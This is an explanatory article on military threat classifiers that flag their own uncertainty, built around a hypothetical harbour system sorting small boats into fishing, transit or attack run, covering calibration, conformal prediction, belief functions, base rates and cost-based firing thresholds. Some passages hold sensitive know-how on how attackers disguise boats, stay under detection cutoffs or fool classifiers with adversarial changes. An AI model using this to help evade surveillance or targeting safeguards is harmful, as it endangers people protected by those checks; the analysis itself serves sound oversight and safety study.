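# Relying on AI threat classifiers that report their own uncertainty to human decision-makers

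## What does it mean for a threat classifier to flag its own uncertainty?

A threat classifier is a program that assigns sensor data, such as drone video or a radar track, to one of a fixed set of classes, at least one of which means danger. Armed forces use these programs to decide where people should look. When the classifier assigns something to a threatening class, it alerts an operator, who checks the alert and passes an assessment to a commander. The commander has the authority to act and is responsible for the result. Some classifiers also attach an uncertainty flag, which is any statement that the classifier's answer may be unreliable, either in the case at hand or for a whole class of activity.

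Military decision support software goes back to the 1970s. Engineers built the early systems from intricate decision trees, while the AI versions extract patterns from large volumes of data, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts. That shift made the output harder to interpret. Tarek Abdelzaher, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, illustrated this in the Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) with the old green radar screen, where operators saw a dot and knew what it meant. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current image classifiers, combines many faint signals into a conclusion such as "tank". The operator often cannot tell why it reached that conclusion or how much confidence to place in it. An uncertainty flag addresses only the second problem.

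The most prominent system in use today is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. Its computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts validate the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach and order the strike, all on one screen. The explainer mentions no confidence score or other flag beside the box. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. Admiral Brad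 Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told reporters that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

Another use is combat identification, which means telling one's own forces from the enemy's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reproduced this task in an experiment where people, with advice from a decision aid, sorted aircraft into friendly and hostile by wing taper, wing tip and tail shape. Ports are a third setting. Companies already sell shore cameras that sort approaching boats by vessel class, and the running example below uses a similar system.

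### From the sensor to the commander

A simple hypothetical example is a coastal surveillance system that watches the approaches to a naval harbour. It classifies the activity of every small boat as "fishing", "transit" or "attack run".

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes attacks in the Red Sea in which Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies in boats to make them look crewed. Small craft are not required to carry a transponder, so the lack of a signal is weak evidence that a boat is hostile. A camera can identify the type of vessel, but only from its appearance, which the attacker controls. Radar measures a vessel's motion but cannot identify its type.

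Radar picks up a boat six nautical miles out and records its position, speed and heading, and a camera on a mast adds a picture. The classifier turns these measurements into three confidence scores that add up to 100 percent, say 70 for "attack run", 25 for "transit" and 5 for "fishing". It gives the class with the highest score as its answer.

That answer reaches the operator only if it meets a threshold. The harbour's staff have set it at 60 percent for "attack run", so this boat triggers an alert. A lower threshold would catch more real attacks but also interrupt the operator for more harmless boats. Reifschneider had to make the same choice for two automatic checks on a boat's motion, and set each cutoff so that about five percent of harmless approaches would exceed it. A threshold that looks reasonable on average can still be a poor one for a particular kind of boat. On traffic held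 back for testing, at least one of the checks raised a false alarm on 4.9 percent of harmless approaches overall, but on 12.3 percent of those by recreational boats.

Another reason to be wary of thresholds is that they turn a matter of degree into a category before any person looks. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story critical of military AI, has a fictional army rate a town's residents from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of belonging to the enemy and count anyone who scores seven or above as a member. The man in the story scores exactly seven, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, and the command signs off quickly. If the command receives only the category, it can't tell a seven from a ten.

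Once the operator at the harbour has the alert, she can zoom the camera, call the boat by radio, ask a patrol craft to look, or dismiss the alert as a mistake. She has little time, because a boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes. In Reifschneider's simulated attacks that began within four miles of the target, the better of the two checks gave a median warning of 2.3 minutes. The commander then decides whether to warn, intercept, fire or wait.

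Only the commander decides what to do about the boat, but other people have already narrowed that decision. Engineers chose the three classes, so the classifier cannot return "smuggler" or "lost tourist". The staff chose the threshold. The operator chose which alerts to pass on and how to word them.

The worth of an alert also depends on the base rate and the predictive value. The base rate is the share of observed boats that are making real attack runs, which is close to zero off most harbours on most days. The predictive value is the share of "attack run" alerts that turn out to be real attacks. When the base rate is very low, the predictive value can be low even for a classifier that rarely errs. A score of 70 percent therefore means a 70 percent chance of an attack only if the classifier is well calibrated for the traffic it faces, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often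 it is right at that confidence.

### Five things a flag can mean

*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a system's prediction from its self-assessment, an extra output that indicates how far a decision-maker should rely on the prediction. The paper lists many forms of self-assessment, from a single confidence score to an "I don't know". In the harbour, "uncertain" could mean any of five things, and the operator would respond differently to each.

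The simplest way for a threat classifier to flag uncertainty is to give even its top class a low score. For example, it might score a boat in haze at the edge of camera range at 45 for "attack run", 30 for "transit" and 25 for "fishing". The evidence for every class is thin, and a clearer picture might favor any of them.

A boat heading straight for the harbour mouth at a steady 20 knots might instead score 48 for "transit", 47 for "attack run" and 5 for "fishing". The top score is about as low as the hazy boat's, but the operator learns much more because the system has nearly ruled out fishing, and she only has to decide between transit and an attack run. A display that shows only the top score leaves this out, so some methods measure the gap between the top two classes.

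An unfamiliar, or "out of distribution", input is one unlike the data used to train the classifier. Suppose a low, half-submerged craft turns up, and the training data included none like it. The scores for the same three classes must still add up to 100 percent, so "fishing" could still score high. Reifschneider notes this weakness in ordinary ship-type classifiers, which assign every track to some class even when it lies outside the normal range of all of them. Detecting such a case requires separately measuring how far the input lies from the training data. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, give a land example in which an enemy repaints its vehicles in a new camouflage pattern, the classifier reports high uncertainty, and the analyst learns not to trust the label. They admit that the scenario is somewhat contrived,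 and it assumes that the classifier's measure of unfamiliarity works.

A standing warning applies to a whole activity class and is in place before any boat appears. The harbour system might come with a notice that it is weak at recognising an "attack run" because its developers had few examples to train and test on. Examples of rare threats are usually scarce. Of the 71,501 labelled vessels in Reifschneider's image collection, 300 were uncrewed attack craft. The collection labelled speedboats only in pictures taken from other vessels, so it could not be used to test how well a shore camera recognises them. *What is Human in Judgment?* also gave participants standing information about the decision aid's confidence. They read how extensively the aid had been tested and trained, but did not get a new score for each aircraft.

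A standing warning applies equally to every alert in the class, so it doesn't help the operator tell a good alert from a bad one. The warning also matters for boats that trigger no alert, because a classifier that is weak on attack runs may label some of them "transit".

Last, the data may be missing or old. If the boat passes behind a headland and radar loses it for two minutes, the score on the screen is based on where the boat was. It may then be sensible for the system to abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and leaves the case to a person. Reifschneider's checks abstain when they have less than two minutes of track to assess a boat's speed, or less than ten minutes to assess how fast a boat labelled "fishing" is closing on the asset it might attack. They also abstain when the camera returns a class that has no cutoff. An operator has to be able to tell abstention from an all-clear,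 since no alert sounds in either case.

### Doubt that more data can remove, and doubt that it cannot

Researchers also divide uncertainty by whether more information would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, so that uncertainty is called reducible (epistemic). Uncertainty about the coin is called irreducible (aleatoric) because there is nothing similar to consult.

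In symbols, let Y be the true class of the boat, D the training data and J the true rule that connects measurements to classes. The usual decomposition is then

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the boat. The first term on the right is the irreducible part, which would remain even for someone who knew the true rule. The second is the reducible part, which is how much knowing the rule would lower the uncertainty.

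A single confidence score does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a probability of one half for heads. Likewise, "50 percent attack run" could mean that half of the boats that move like this one are attacking, or that the training data held nothing like this boat.

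A new kind of measurement might still reduce uncertainty that is called "irreducible", though. A fishing boat on its way home and an attacker in its first mile may have the same speed and heading, and a million more such tracks would not separate them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate when a second is added, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes the same observation. Similarly, more photographs will not distinguish a fishing boat converted for an attack from an ordinary one, and the camera system may well label it "fishing" with high confidence and no flag, but its motion can reveal the threat. In Reifschneider's simulations, a check on how fast a boat was closing on its target caught 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by craft that the camera system had labelled recreational.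 Those attacks were computer-generated endings attached to recorded transponder tracks, so the figure is weak evidence of performance at sea. An attacker who knows the cutoff can also stay under it, but would then take about half an hour to cover the last six miles.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some of the doubt classed as reducible survives any amount of additional data from the same source. In its construction, all the training cases come from a region where the labels are as random as coin flips, while the case of interest lies in another region and depends on a hidden fact. More data from the first region does not reduce the doubt about that case, but one observation from the other region removes it. In a less extreme version, a small share of the training cases is informative, and the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to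 that share.

Attack runs off a quiet harbour come close to this. Another year of ordinary traffic, such as fishing boats, would teach the classifier almost nothing about attacks, while a staged exercise with fast boats might teach it more in a week. Researchers still disagree about how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that errors from an ill-suited model count as one kind or the other depending on the definition.

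For the people on watch, whether a doubt is labelled reducible or irreducible matters less than whether they can resolve it in time. In the research literature, "more data" usually means more training data, which takes months to arrive. An operator has minutes, and in that time the supposedly irreducible doubt can be the easier one to remove, because she can keep watching until the fishing boat turns for its berth. Doubt about the half-submerged craft is harder to remove. It is reducible in principle, but the classifier won't be retrained that night, so a person has to look at the picture and work out what the craft is.

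### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. It describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". Over-reliance is also called "automation bias". At the harbour, the commander who fires on a trawler because the screen read "attack run" has over-relied, and so has the operator who lets a disguised boat through because the screen read "fishing". The operator who dismisses a correct alert after a week of false ones has under-relied.

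Without flags, an operator who cannot check every alert can only adjust how much she trusts the classifier overall. If she trusts it less, she accepts fewer wrong alerts but also rejects more right ones. If she trusts it more, the reverse happens. Flags that tend to fall on wrong alerts let her reduce both errors, because she can focus on checking the flagged alerts and accept the others more readily. But if flags fall on right and wrong alerts alike, she spends time checking good alerts and accepts bad ones.

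Tomsett and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean matching trust to a system's actual trustworthiness, which is different from calibrating its scores. They argue that soldiers in a hastily formed coalition especially need help with this, because they may be using a partner's software for the first time, on data it was not built for, with no chance to learn from experience where it fails. They support flags by argument, not experiment, and the flags they discuss mark doubt about individual answers. A standing warning on "attack run" is cruder because it lowers trust in every alert of that class, which helps only if the operator already trusted those alerts too much.

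## How does a classifier estimate its uncertainty, and when is the estimate wrong?

Engineers have several ways to compute an uncertainty flag, and each misses a different kind of mistake.

### Scores, cut-offs and abstention

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each class. A formula called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw numbers of 2.64 for "attack run", 1.61 for "transit" and 0 for "fishing" become 70, 25 and 5 percent, the scores for the boat that triggered the harbour alert. Softmax makes the scores add up to 100 percent, as probabilities do, but it doesn't compare them with how often the classifier is right.

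The flag that takes the least computation compares the classifier's top score with a cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by Ayla Reed, a US Air Force major, sketches such a rule, with illustrative numbers, for identifying spacecraft from infrared data. Above 95 percent, the system updates the catalogue by itself. Between 75 and 95 percent, it looks for a match in signals intelligence or sends the case to a person.

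The top score alone doesn't show whether another class scored almost as high. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a "doubt" score, which is 1 divided by the gap between the top class's score and a rival's. The boat in haze, at 45% against 30%, gets a doubt of about 7, while the boat at 48% against 47% gets 100. The paper doesn't test the measure on data.

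As for where to put the cut-off, the engineer C. K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and handing the case to a person costs d. If the top class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should abstain whenever

p < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, if a check by the operator is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should abstain when its confidence is below 80 percent. The rule gives the lowest average loss only if the scores are true probabilities and all errors are equally bad, which missed attacks and false alarms plainly are not. Canal and colleagues describe a more flexible approach called learning to reject, in which the system also learns during training when to abstain, with the most weight on the worst errors.

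### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also build a deep ensemble by training several networks separately, each from a different random starting point, and averaging their scores. A variant that takes less computation runs one network several times, randomly switching off parts of it each time.

Suppose four networks each give a boat a 50 percent probability of "attack run" and 50 percent of "transit". In a second case, two networks give "attack run" 90 percent and the other two give it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both. The average uncertainty of the individual networks, which estimates the irreducible part, is 1 bit in the first case and 0.47 bits in the second. The remaining 0.53 bits in the second case come from disagreement between the networks and estimate the reducible part.

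This method can fail because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If no training picture showed a half-submerged craft, all four may label one "fishing", and the ensemble then reports no disagreement.

### Tests for unfamiliar input

To catch such a craft, engineers add a test for unfamiliar input. One common test measures how far an image's features, the network's internal description of it, lie from those of each known class. Another treats a low highest class score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

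Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither test measures what its users want to know. They trained a network to sort pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The distance test rated a randomly chosen dog as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar picture only 53.7 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned them. The low-score test instead detects inputs that the network can't clearly assign to one of its classes. It would flag an ordinary boat in haze but pass a strange craft that happened to score high for "fishing".

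Larger models, ensembles and training on deliberately odd examples did not remove the problem. Restricting the distance test to the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features chosen for one kind of image made detection of other kinds worse. Li and colleagues accept that these tests do reasonably well on some benchmarks. Harbour staff could therefore tune a test to detect a half-submerged craft they have photographed, but they would have little reason to rely on it to flag a type of craft nobody had anticipated.

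### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes, with a guaranteed rate at which the set contains the right one. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to decide when to raise an alert in flight tests, at a miss rate the user chooses. The same mathematics works for the harbour:

1. Take 99 past boats whose true class is known.
2. For each, compute a strangeness value: 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the true class.
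3. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.78.
4. For a new boat, include every class with a score of at least 0.22.

The boat at 70, 25 and 5 percent gets the set "attack run or transit", and the boat in haze gets all three classes. The guarantee holds if the new boat is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 boats is equally likely. The new boat's strangeness is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of lying at or below the 90th value. For N past cases and a miss rate ε, the rank to use is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

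This guarantee is an average over all boats, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for any particular subgroup. If one boat in a thousand is attacking, the sets could leave out "attack run" for every real attacker and still contain the correct label 99.9 percent of the time. The staff could calibrate on attack runs alone, but the rank formula then requires at least 9 recorded attacks for a 90 percent guarantee and at least 99 for a 99 percent one, and few harbours have that many.

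The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from old ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease developed on one patient population on another. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, but did so only 22 to 25 percent of the time. Two models still gave almost every patient a single class, which looks decisive, and were wrong for about three quarters of them.

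The kidney paper treats such a collapse as a useful alarm. This is right, but the collapse can be detected only after someone learns the true classes. Tests that don't need the true classes are less informative. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected a change in the data in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to how far the hit rate fell. The model's reliance on its single most important input predicted the drop better. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), making the sets larger restored much of the lost hit rate on corrupted images. With only three classes, though, larger sets soon include all of them and rule nothing out.

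### Keeping ignorance apart from an even split

A classifier score of 50 percent does not show whether the evidence is balanced or missing. Belief functions do, because they can assign belief to a group of classes without dividing it among the members. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) applies them to military tracking. If the evidence is balanced, "adversary" and "civilian" each get a belief of 0.5, whereas if it is missing, "adversary or civilian" gets a belief of 1.

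Farrell's worked example has two tracks that cross. Before they meet, the evidence gives one of them 0.9 for adversary and 0.1 for civilian, and the other the reverse. Once they separate, the radar can't tell which is which. Systems have usually either marked both as unknown, which discards what the evidence showed, or left the labels alone, which gives each an even chance of being wrong. Farrell combines the two sets of beliefs by multiplication:

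- adversary: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- civilian: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- adversary or civilian: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The system keeps these estimates for both tracks until new evidence arrives. If a camera shows that one vessel is civilian, the system can deduce that the other is the adversary. This deduction is powerful but risky, because it is only as reliable as the original evidence that one of them was an adversary.

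To support a decision, the model converts beliefs back into probabilities by splitting the 0.82 equally between the two classes, so each gets 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50. If a screen shows only the 0.50, the reader can't tell whether the model had little evidence or evenly balanced evidence, which is the distinction the method is designed to preserve.

Belief functions can also assign belief to a class that nobody listed. In an example Farrell borrows, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has a migraine, another is 99 percent sure of an allergy, and each gives a stroke a 1 percent chance. Standard ways of combining evidence must divide all the belief among the listed diagnoses, so they put the probability of a stroke at 100 percent. Farrell's model assigns 0.01 percent to a stroke and 99.99 percent to "none of these".

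In the harbour version, a camera would give "fishing" 99 percent and "transit" 1 percent, while a motion check would give "attack run" 99 percent and "transit" 1 percent. The standard answer, "transit", is absurd. "None of these" is better but may also be wrong, because the combination rule is valid only if both sources are reliable, and the camera may have misclassified a disguised boat. The operator can use the fact that the sources conflict.

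### Calibration and its error

Whatever the method, its numbers need checking against results. The usual measure of how far a classifier is from being calibrated is expected calibration error. Testers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share that is right in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − average confidence_b|

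Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose the harbour system issued 100 alerts scored 0.9, of which 70 were right, and 100 scored 0.6, of which 55 were right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125

On average, confidence differed from the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The system was overconfident in both groups, but the formula ignores the direction of the error and would give the same figure if confidence were too low by the same amount. The result also depends on how testers draw the groups and is unreliable for small test sets. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) notes that the measure remains popular despite several papers arguing against it, perhaps because it is easy to understand.

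A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If one boat in a thousand attacks, a program that gives every boat a 0.1 percent chance of attacking is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which boats will attack.

More seriously for threat alerts, a classifier can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about one class. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 980 are "fishing" or "transit" and 20 are "attack run". If 892 of the 980 and 8 of the 20 are right, then 900 of the 1,000 are right and the calibration error is zero. But only 40 percent of the "attack run" alerts are right, even though the classifier reported 90 percent confidence in each.

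Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built artificial data with this flaw. Overconfidence in one region cancelled underconfidence in another, so the standard chart looked almost perfect. Their method found the hidden regions without needing their locations in advance.

The obvious remedy is to measure calibration separately for each class. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) did so and found that two models tended to be overconfident on rare species, while two others were too cautious on both rare and common species. It also notes that a single case can change the measure substantially when a class has few examples. Eight right out of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The standing warning about "attack run" may therefore be the most that the harbour system's developers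 can honestly offer.

### New conditions

According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple fix called temperature scaling worked well on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before softmax turns them into probabilities. This never changes the order of the classes. With T = 2, probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent become 54, 32 and 14 percent.

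In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested how changes in the data affect calibration. Calibration error rose on corrupted images, and more so as the corruption got worse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that ensembles were affected least.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image networks are underconfident on familiar photographs. The network ConvNeXt, for example, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. As the images became more corrupted, the uncorrected networks' calibration error fell, because their accuracy dropped towards their modest confidence. Applying temperature scaling beforehand could therefore increase the error on corrupted images. For a network called EVA, it raised the error by 0.034 at the worst level of corruption.

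On pictures of skin lesions, though, calibration again got worse as errors increased. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs. Military users of radar or infrared images may not have as many similar images to train on.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration under real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of models adapted from large pretrained ones were the best calibrated. Improving calibration under new conditions often made it somewhat worse under the old ones.

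Results were less encouraging in the study closest to military surveillance, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent under medium cloud and to 15 percent under the heaviest cloud. This loss is unsurprising because cloud hides what the networks have to classify, but their confidence did not fall with their accuracy. Among the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling did not reduce the calibration error under medium cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

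Ensembles helped somewhat. Another method halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Abstaining on the least confident tenth of answers, the natural safeguard, no longer raised accuracy because so many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues used simulated damage and retrained only the last layer of each network, so a fully retrained system might do better. But the networks' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so a harbour that tests its classifier only in fair weather learns very little about how far to trust it in fog.

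### A changed base rate

Calibration can also fail when the proportion of hostile boats differs from that in training, even if the boats look the same. Real attacks are scarce, so developers often balance their data artificially, using similar numbers of hostile and harmless examples. Suppose they trained and calibrated the harbour system on 1,000 hostile and 1,000 harmless boats, and 100 of these scored 90 percent for "attack run". If the score was accurate, 90 of them were hostile and 10 were harmless, so 9 percent of hostile boats and 1 percent of harmless ones get this score.

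If 1 in 100 boats off the real harbour is hostile, then among 10,000 boats, 9 of the 100 hostile ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones will get a score of 90 percent. A boat with that score then has a 9 in 108 chance of being hostile, or about 8 percent. If 1 in 1,000 boats is hostile, the chance is under 1 percent.

In general, one multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

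9/1 × (1/99) / (1/1) = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12

The alert still raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 8 percent. That is enough to justify a closer look, whereas a 90 percent chance might seem to justify opening fire.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. With two classes, a score above one half stays above one half when the raw numbers are divided by any positive constant. The odds formula can make the correction if hostile and harmless boats each still look and behave as they did in the training data, and if somebody knows the new base rate. Usually nobody knows it, and it may jump overnight when a war begins without changing the score on the screen.

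### Deception and stale records

Calibration describes how often a score proved right in past cases, but an attacker can choose the next case. An attacker who learns that the camera gives converted fishing boats a 95 percent score for "fishing" will send converted fishing boats. A long record of correctly identifying real trawlers at 95 percent then can't show whether the chosen boat is really fishing. The conformal guarantee fails for the same reason, because a boat chosen to fool the system is not exchangeable with boats that were just passing.

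The attacker can also fool a classifier with a disguise that would not fool a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, calculated changes to an image can make a network assign it the wrong class with high confidence. Recalibrating on old data does not prevent this, but a second sensor that the same trick does not fool may help, as the check on a boat's motion did in Reifschneider's simulations.

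Outdated information causes errors that are harder to notice. Farrell describes a case in which evidence correctly identifies a track as an adversary, but the track later gets mixed up with a civilian one. An operator who doesn't know about the mix-up will apply the evidence to the wrong vessel, and the result could be catastrophic. A confidence score assigned before the mix-up stays high.

Reed proposes attaching an uncertainty figure to every piece of military information and carrying it through to the final decision. If a sensor is right 95 percent of the time, its video feed is sound 99 percent of the time, and the intelligence used to aim it is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is about 85 percent, assuming their failures are independent. Showing that figure would be more candid than showing the sensor's 95 percent alone. However, someone has to supply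 the 90 percent and lower it as the intelligence ages, because the calculation can't reveal that a building in a database changed hands years ago.

### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can summarise an alert and add that it is "90 percent sure". It generates that phrase like the rest of its text, so the number may not match the classifier's score or any other measurement. Developers can instead use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, but these numbers need calibrating too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that calibration often varied with the kind of question, although some models were off by about the same amount for every kind.

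AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), tests whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. On its main score, models gain points for right answers and lose them for wrong ones, but not for declining to answer. At launch, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

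Other developers' models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is at 8 percent, so a low rate is no sign of wide knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent. These rates come from factual questions and do not carry over to identifying boats on radar. But they show that models released within months of each other differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess, so a navy that changes the model behind its alert summaries would have to test again how often "90 percent sure" turns out to be right.

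## How should a flagged alert change a commander's decision?

A flagged alert changes the chance that a boat is attacking, and the commander has to weigh that chance against the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose 1,000 boats approach the harbour and 10 of them are attacking. The classifier gives these invented results:

| Output | Attackers | Harmless boats | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
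| Confident alert | 7 | 7 | 7 in 14, or 50% |
| Flagged alert | 2 | 43 | 2 in 45, or 4.4% |
| Silence | 1 | 940 | 1 in 941, or 0.1% |

Without flags, the operator would get 59 alerts, each with a 15 percent chance of being real. The flags split them into a small unflagged group, in which each alert has an even chance of being real, and a large flagged group, in which most of the boats are harmless. A flagged alert is still weak evidence of a threat, so it would be a mistake to read the flag as a sign that the boat is safe. A flagged boat is over four times as likely to be attacking as the average boat, and about 40 times as likely as a boat that triggers no alert.

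An alert's predictive value is the chance that the flagged boat is an attacker. Developers often advertise the hit rate instead, which is the share of attackers that trigger an alert. Here the hit rate is 90 percent and only 5 percent of harmless boats cause a false alarm, yet most alerts are false. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) explain in *Not all information is equal* that people struggle to work out the predictive value from the hit rate because they may not know the base rate, may ignore it, or may confuse the hit rate with the predictive value.

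Bayes' rule gives the same answers in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often attackers trigger a given output than harmless boats do. Attackers trigger a flagged alert 20 percent of the time and harmless boats 4.3 percent of the time, so the ratio for a flagged alert is 4.6. This raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 2:43, or a chance of about 4 percent. The ratio is 99 for a confident alert and about 0.1 for no alert. If war breaks out and 1 boat in 20 is attacking, the same flagged alert means about a 20 percent chance of attack, provided nothing else about the traffic has changed.

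The 4.4 percent is also an average over different kinds of flag. It may suit a boat in haze, since the classifier has seen many of those. It is a poor guide to the half-submerged craft because, as Canal and colleagues note, a high score for unfamiliarity means the model's output carries little information about the true class. In that case the commander should adjust the odds very little in either direction and rely on other evidence.

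### The threshold for acting

Suppose the commander can only fire or hold fire. Let p be the chance of attack, W the cost of a wrongful attack on a harmless boat, and M the cost of a missed attacker. If correct decisions cost nothing, firing costs (1 − p) × W on average and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is therefore cheaper when

p > W / (W + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the rule in this form and credits it to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan's central point is that the best action may be the one that suits the less likely possibility. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

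If both mistakes are assigned a harm of 100, the threshold for firing is 50 percent. The commander should hold fire after a flagged alert, while a confident alert falls exactly on the threshold.

Elkan also warns that all gains and losses must be measured from the same baseline. If staff count saving a ship as a gain from firing and also count losing it as a loss from holding fire, they count the ship twice and lower the threshold for firing from 50 to 33 percent.

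It is easy to miscalculate how likely a threat must be before acting on it is worthwhile. Canal and colleagues describe a player who can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing, with an AI system estimating the chance that the box is full. They calculate that opening it pays if the chance is above 25 percent, because they compare a net gain of $80 with the $20 she could keep. But a player who opens a full box ends up with $100, not $80, so the correct threshold is 20 percent.

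Their main point holds despite the error. The decision depends only on whether a score falls above or below the threshold, so the score needs to be accurate near the threshold and can be rough elsewhere. If missing a real attack is much worse than wrongly attacking a harmless target, the threshold is close to zero. The harbour staff would then need accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check when attacks are rare.

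### The value of a closer look

The commander can often send a patrol craft or wait for a better picture. Suppose a closer look costs 1 and always settles the matter. The average costs per boat are then:

| Output | Fire | Hold fire | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident alert | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Flagged alert | 95.6 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Silence | 99.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

A commander's best choice is to look after any alert, flagged or not, and to hold fire when there is no alert. If there is no time to look after a flagged alert, holding fire is much better than firing.

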